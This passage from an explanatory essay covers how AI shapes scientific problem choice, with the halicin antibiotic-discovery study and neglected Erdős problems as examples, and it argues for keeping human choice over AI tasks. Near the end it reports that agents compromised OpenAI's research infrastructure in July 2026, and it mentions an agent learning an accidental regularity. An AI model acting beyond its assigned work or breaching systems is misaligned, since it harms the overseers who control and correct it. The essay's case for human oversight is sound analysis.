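The researchers suggest that AI draws work towards subjects with plenty of data. If so, the narrowing could happen without the tools having any bias about which problems matter, because people choose problems the tools can handle. Scientists who take up AI may also have already had different interests from those who don't. Many of the papers came out before any language model could suggest a research question, so the narrowing is poor evidence about the priorities of current systems.

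A new dataset could help distinguish the explanations. If a large set of measurements on a neglected disease were released and AI-assisted work on that disease soon increased, data would be the likely cause. If researchers with equally good data on two diseases kept choosing the more familiar one after consulting a model, the model's advice would be a more likely cause.

### Choosing neglected tasks on purpose

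People can also choose tasks that make a system work on problems the market or the written record neglects. For example, resistant bacteria make new antibiotics necessary, but companies earn little from them because patients take them only briefly and doctors hold them in reserve.

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, tested whether 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a neural network to predict the result from a compound's structure and used it to rank about 6,000 other compounds from a library of existing and experimental drugs. Of the 99 highly ranked compounds they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One of these, which they named halicin, was originally a candidate for treating diabetes, and its structure is unlike that of conventional antibiotics. It also worked in infected mice, though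 this doesn't establish that it would work as a medicine for people. The network found a candidate that people had overlooked, within a commercially neglected problem that the researchers had chosen.

The same approach could correct neglect that a model learns from text. If a medical model seldom considers diet, developers can raise the share of malnutrition cases in its training tasks. At first, they might have to include a hint about the patient's meals so that the model sometimes succeeds, then remove it later. But if scurvy made up a fifth of the training cases, the model might start to suspect it in patients who eat fruit every day.

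A list of open problems is sometimes enough to lead an AI system to ones that people have overlooked. As Epoch AI notes, many of Erdős's problems never attracted much attention and eventually took people or AI only a modest effort to solve. They had stayed open partly because hardly anyone had tried them. But leaving most of them unsolved was probably no great loss to mathematics, and Bloom's selection was necessary because neglected problems are often unimportant. Deliberate selection also works only when somebody has noticed the neglect. The researchers who found halicin, for example, knew that the world needed antibiotics before they trained their model.

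### The case for keeping human choice

Suppose a hospital's AI system reports that orders for bed linen are the most important problem the staff are overlooking. It may have discovered a real problem or learned an accidental regularity, like the agent that ran past the coin. The staff can check their records if the system adds that linen orders rise ten days before each outbreak of infection, but if it says only that it is confident, they cannot tell which it has done. When people choose a system's tasks and rewards, they hold it to concerns they can recognise and check, which would exclude some real discoveries but also catch many mistakes.

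A system that departs from its assigned work may also do harm without finding anything important. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

The weakness of this case is that the people who choose have blind spots too, and at present they are a small group of company employees, contractors and specialists. A sensible compromise is for systems to propose problems and for people to decide which to pursue. The systems would have to explain each problem in terms that people can assess.

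People would soon struggle to keep up with the proposals. Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to work out what OpenAI's October release contains. If systems proposed neglected problems at a similar rate, people would probably use another language model to shorten the list, and that model might discard the most unfamiliar proposals before anyone read them. Reviewers could check for this by reading a random sample of the rejected proposals.
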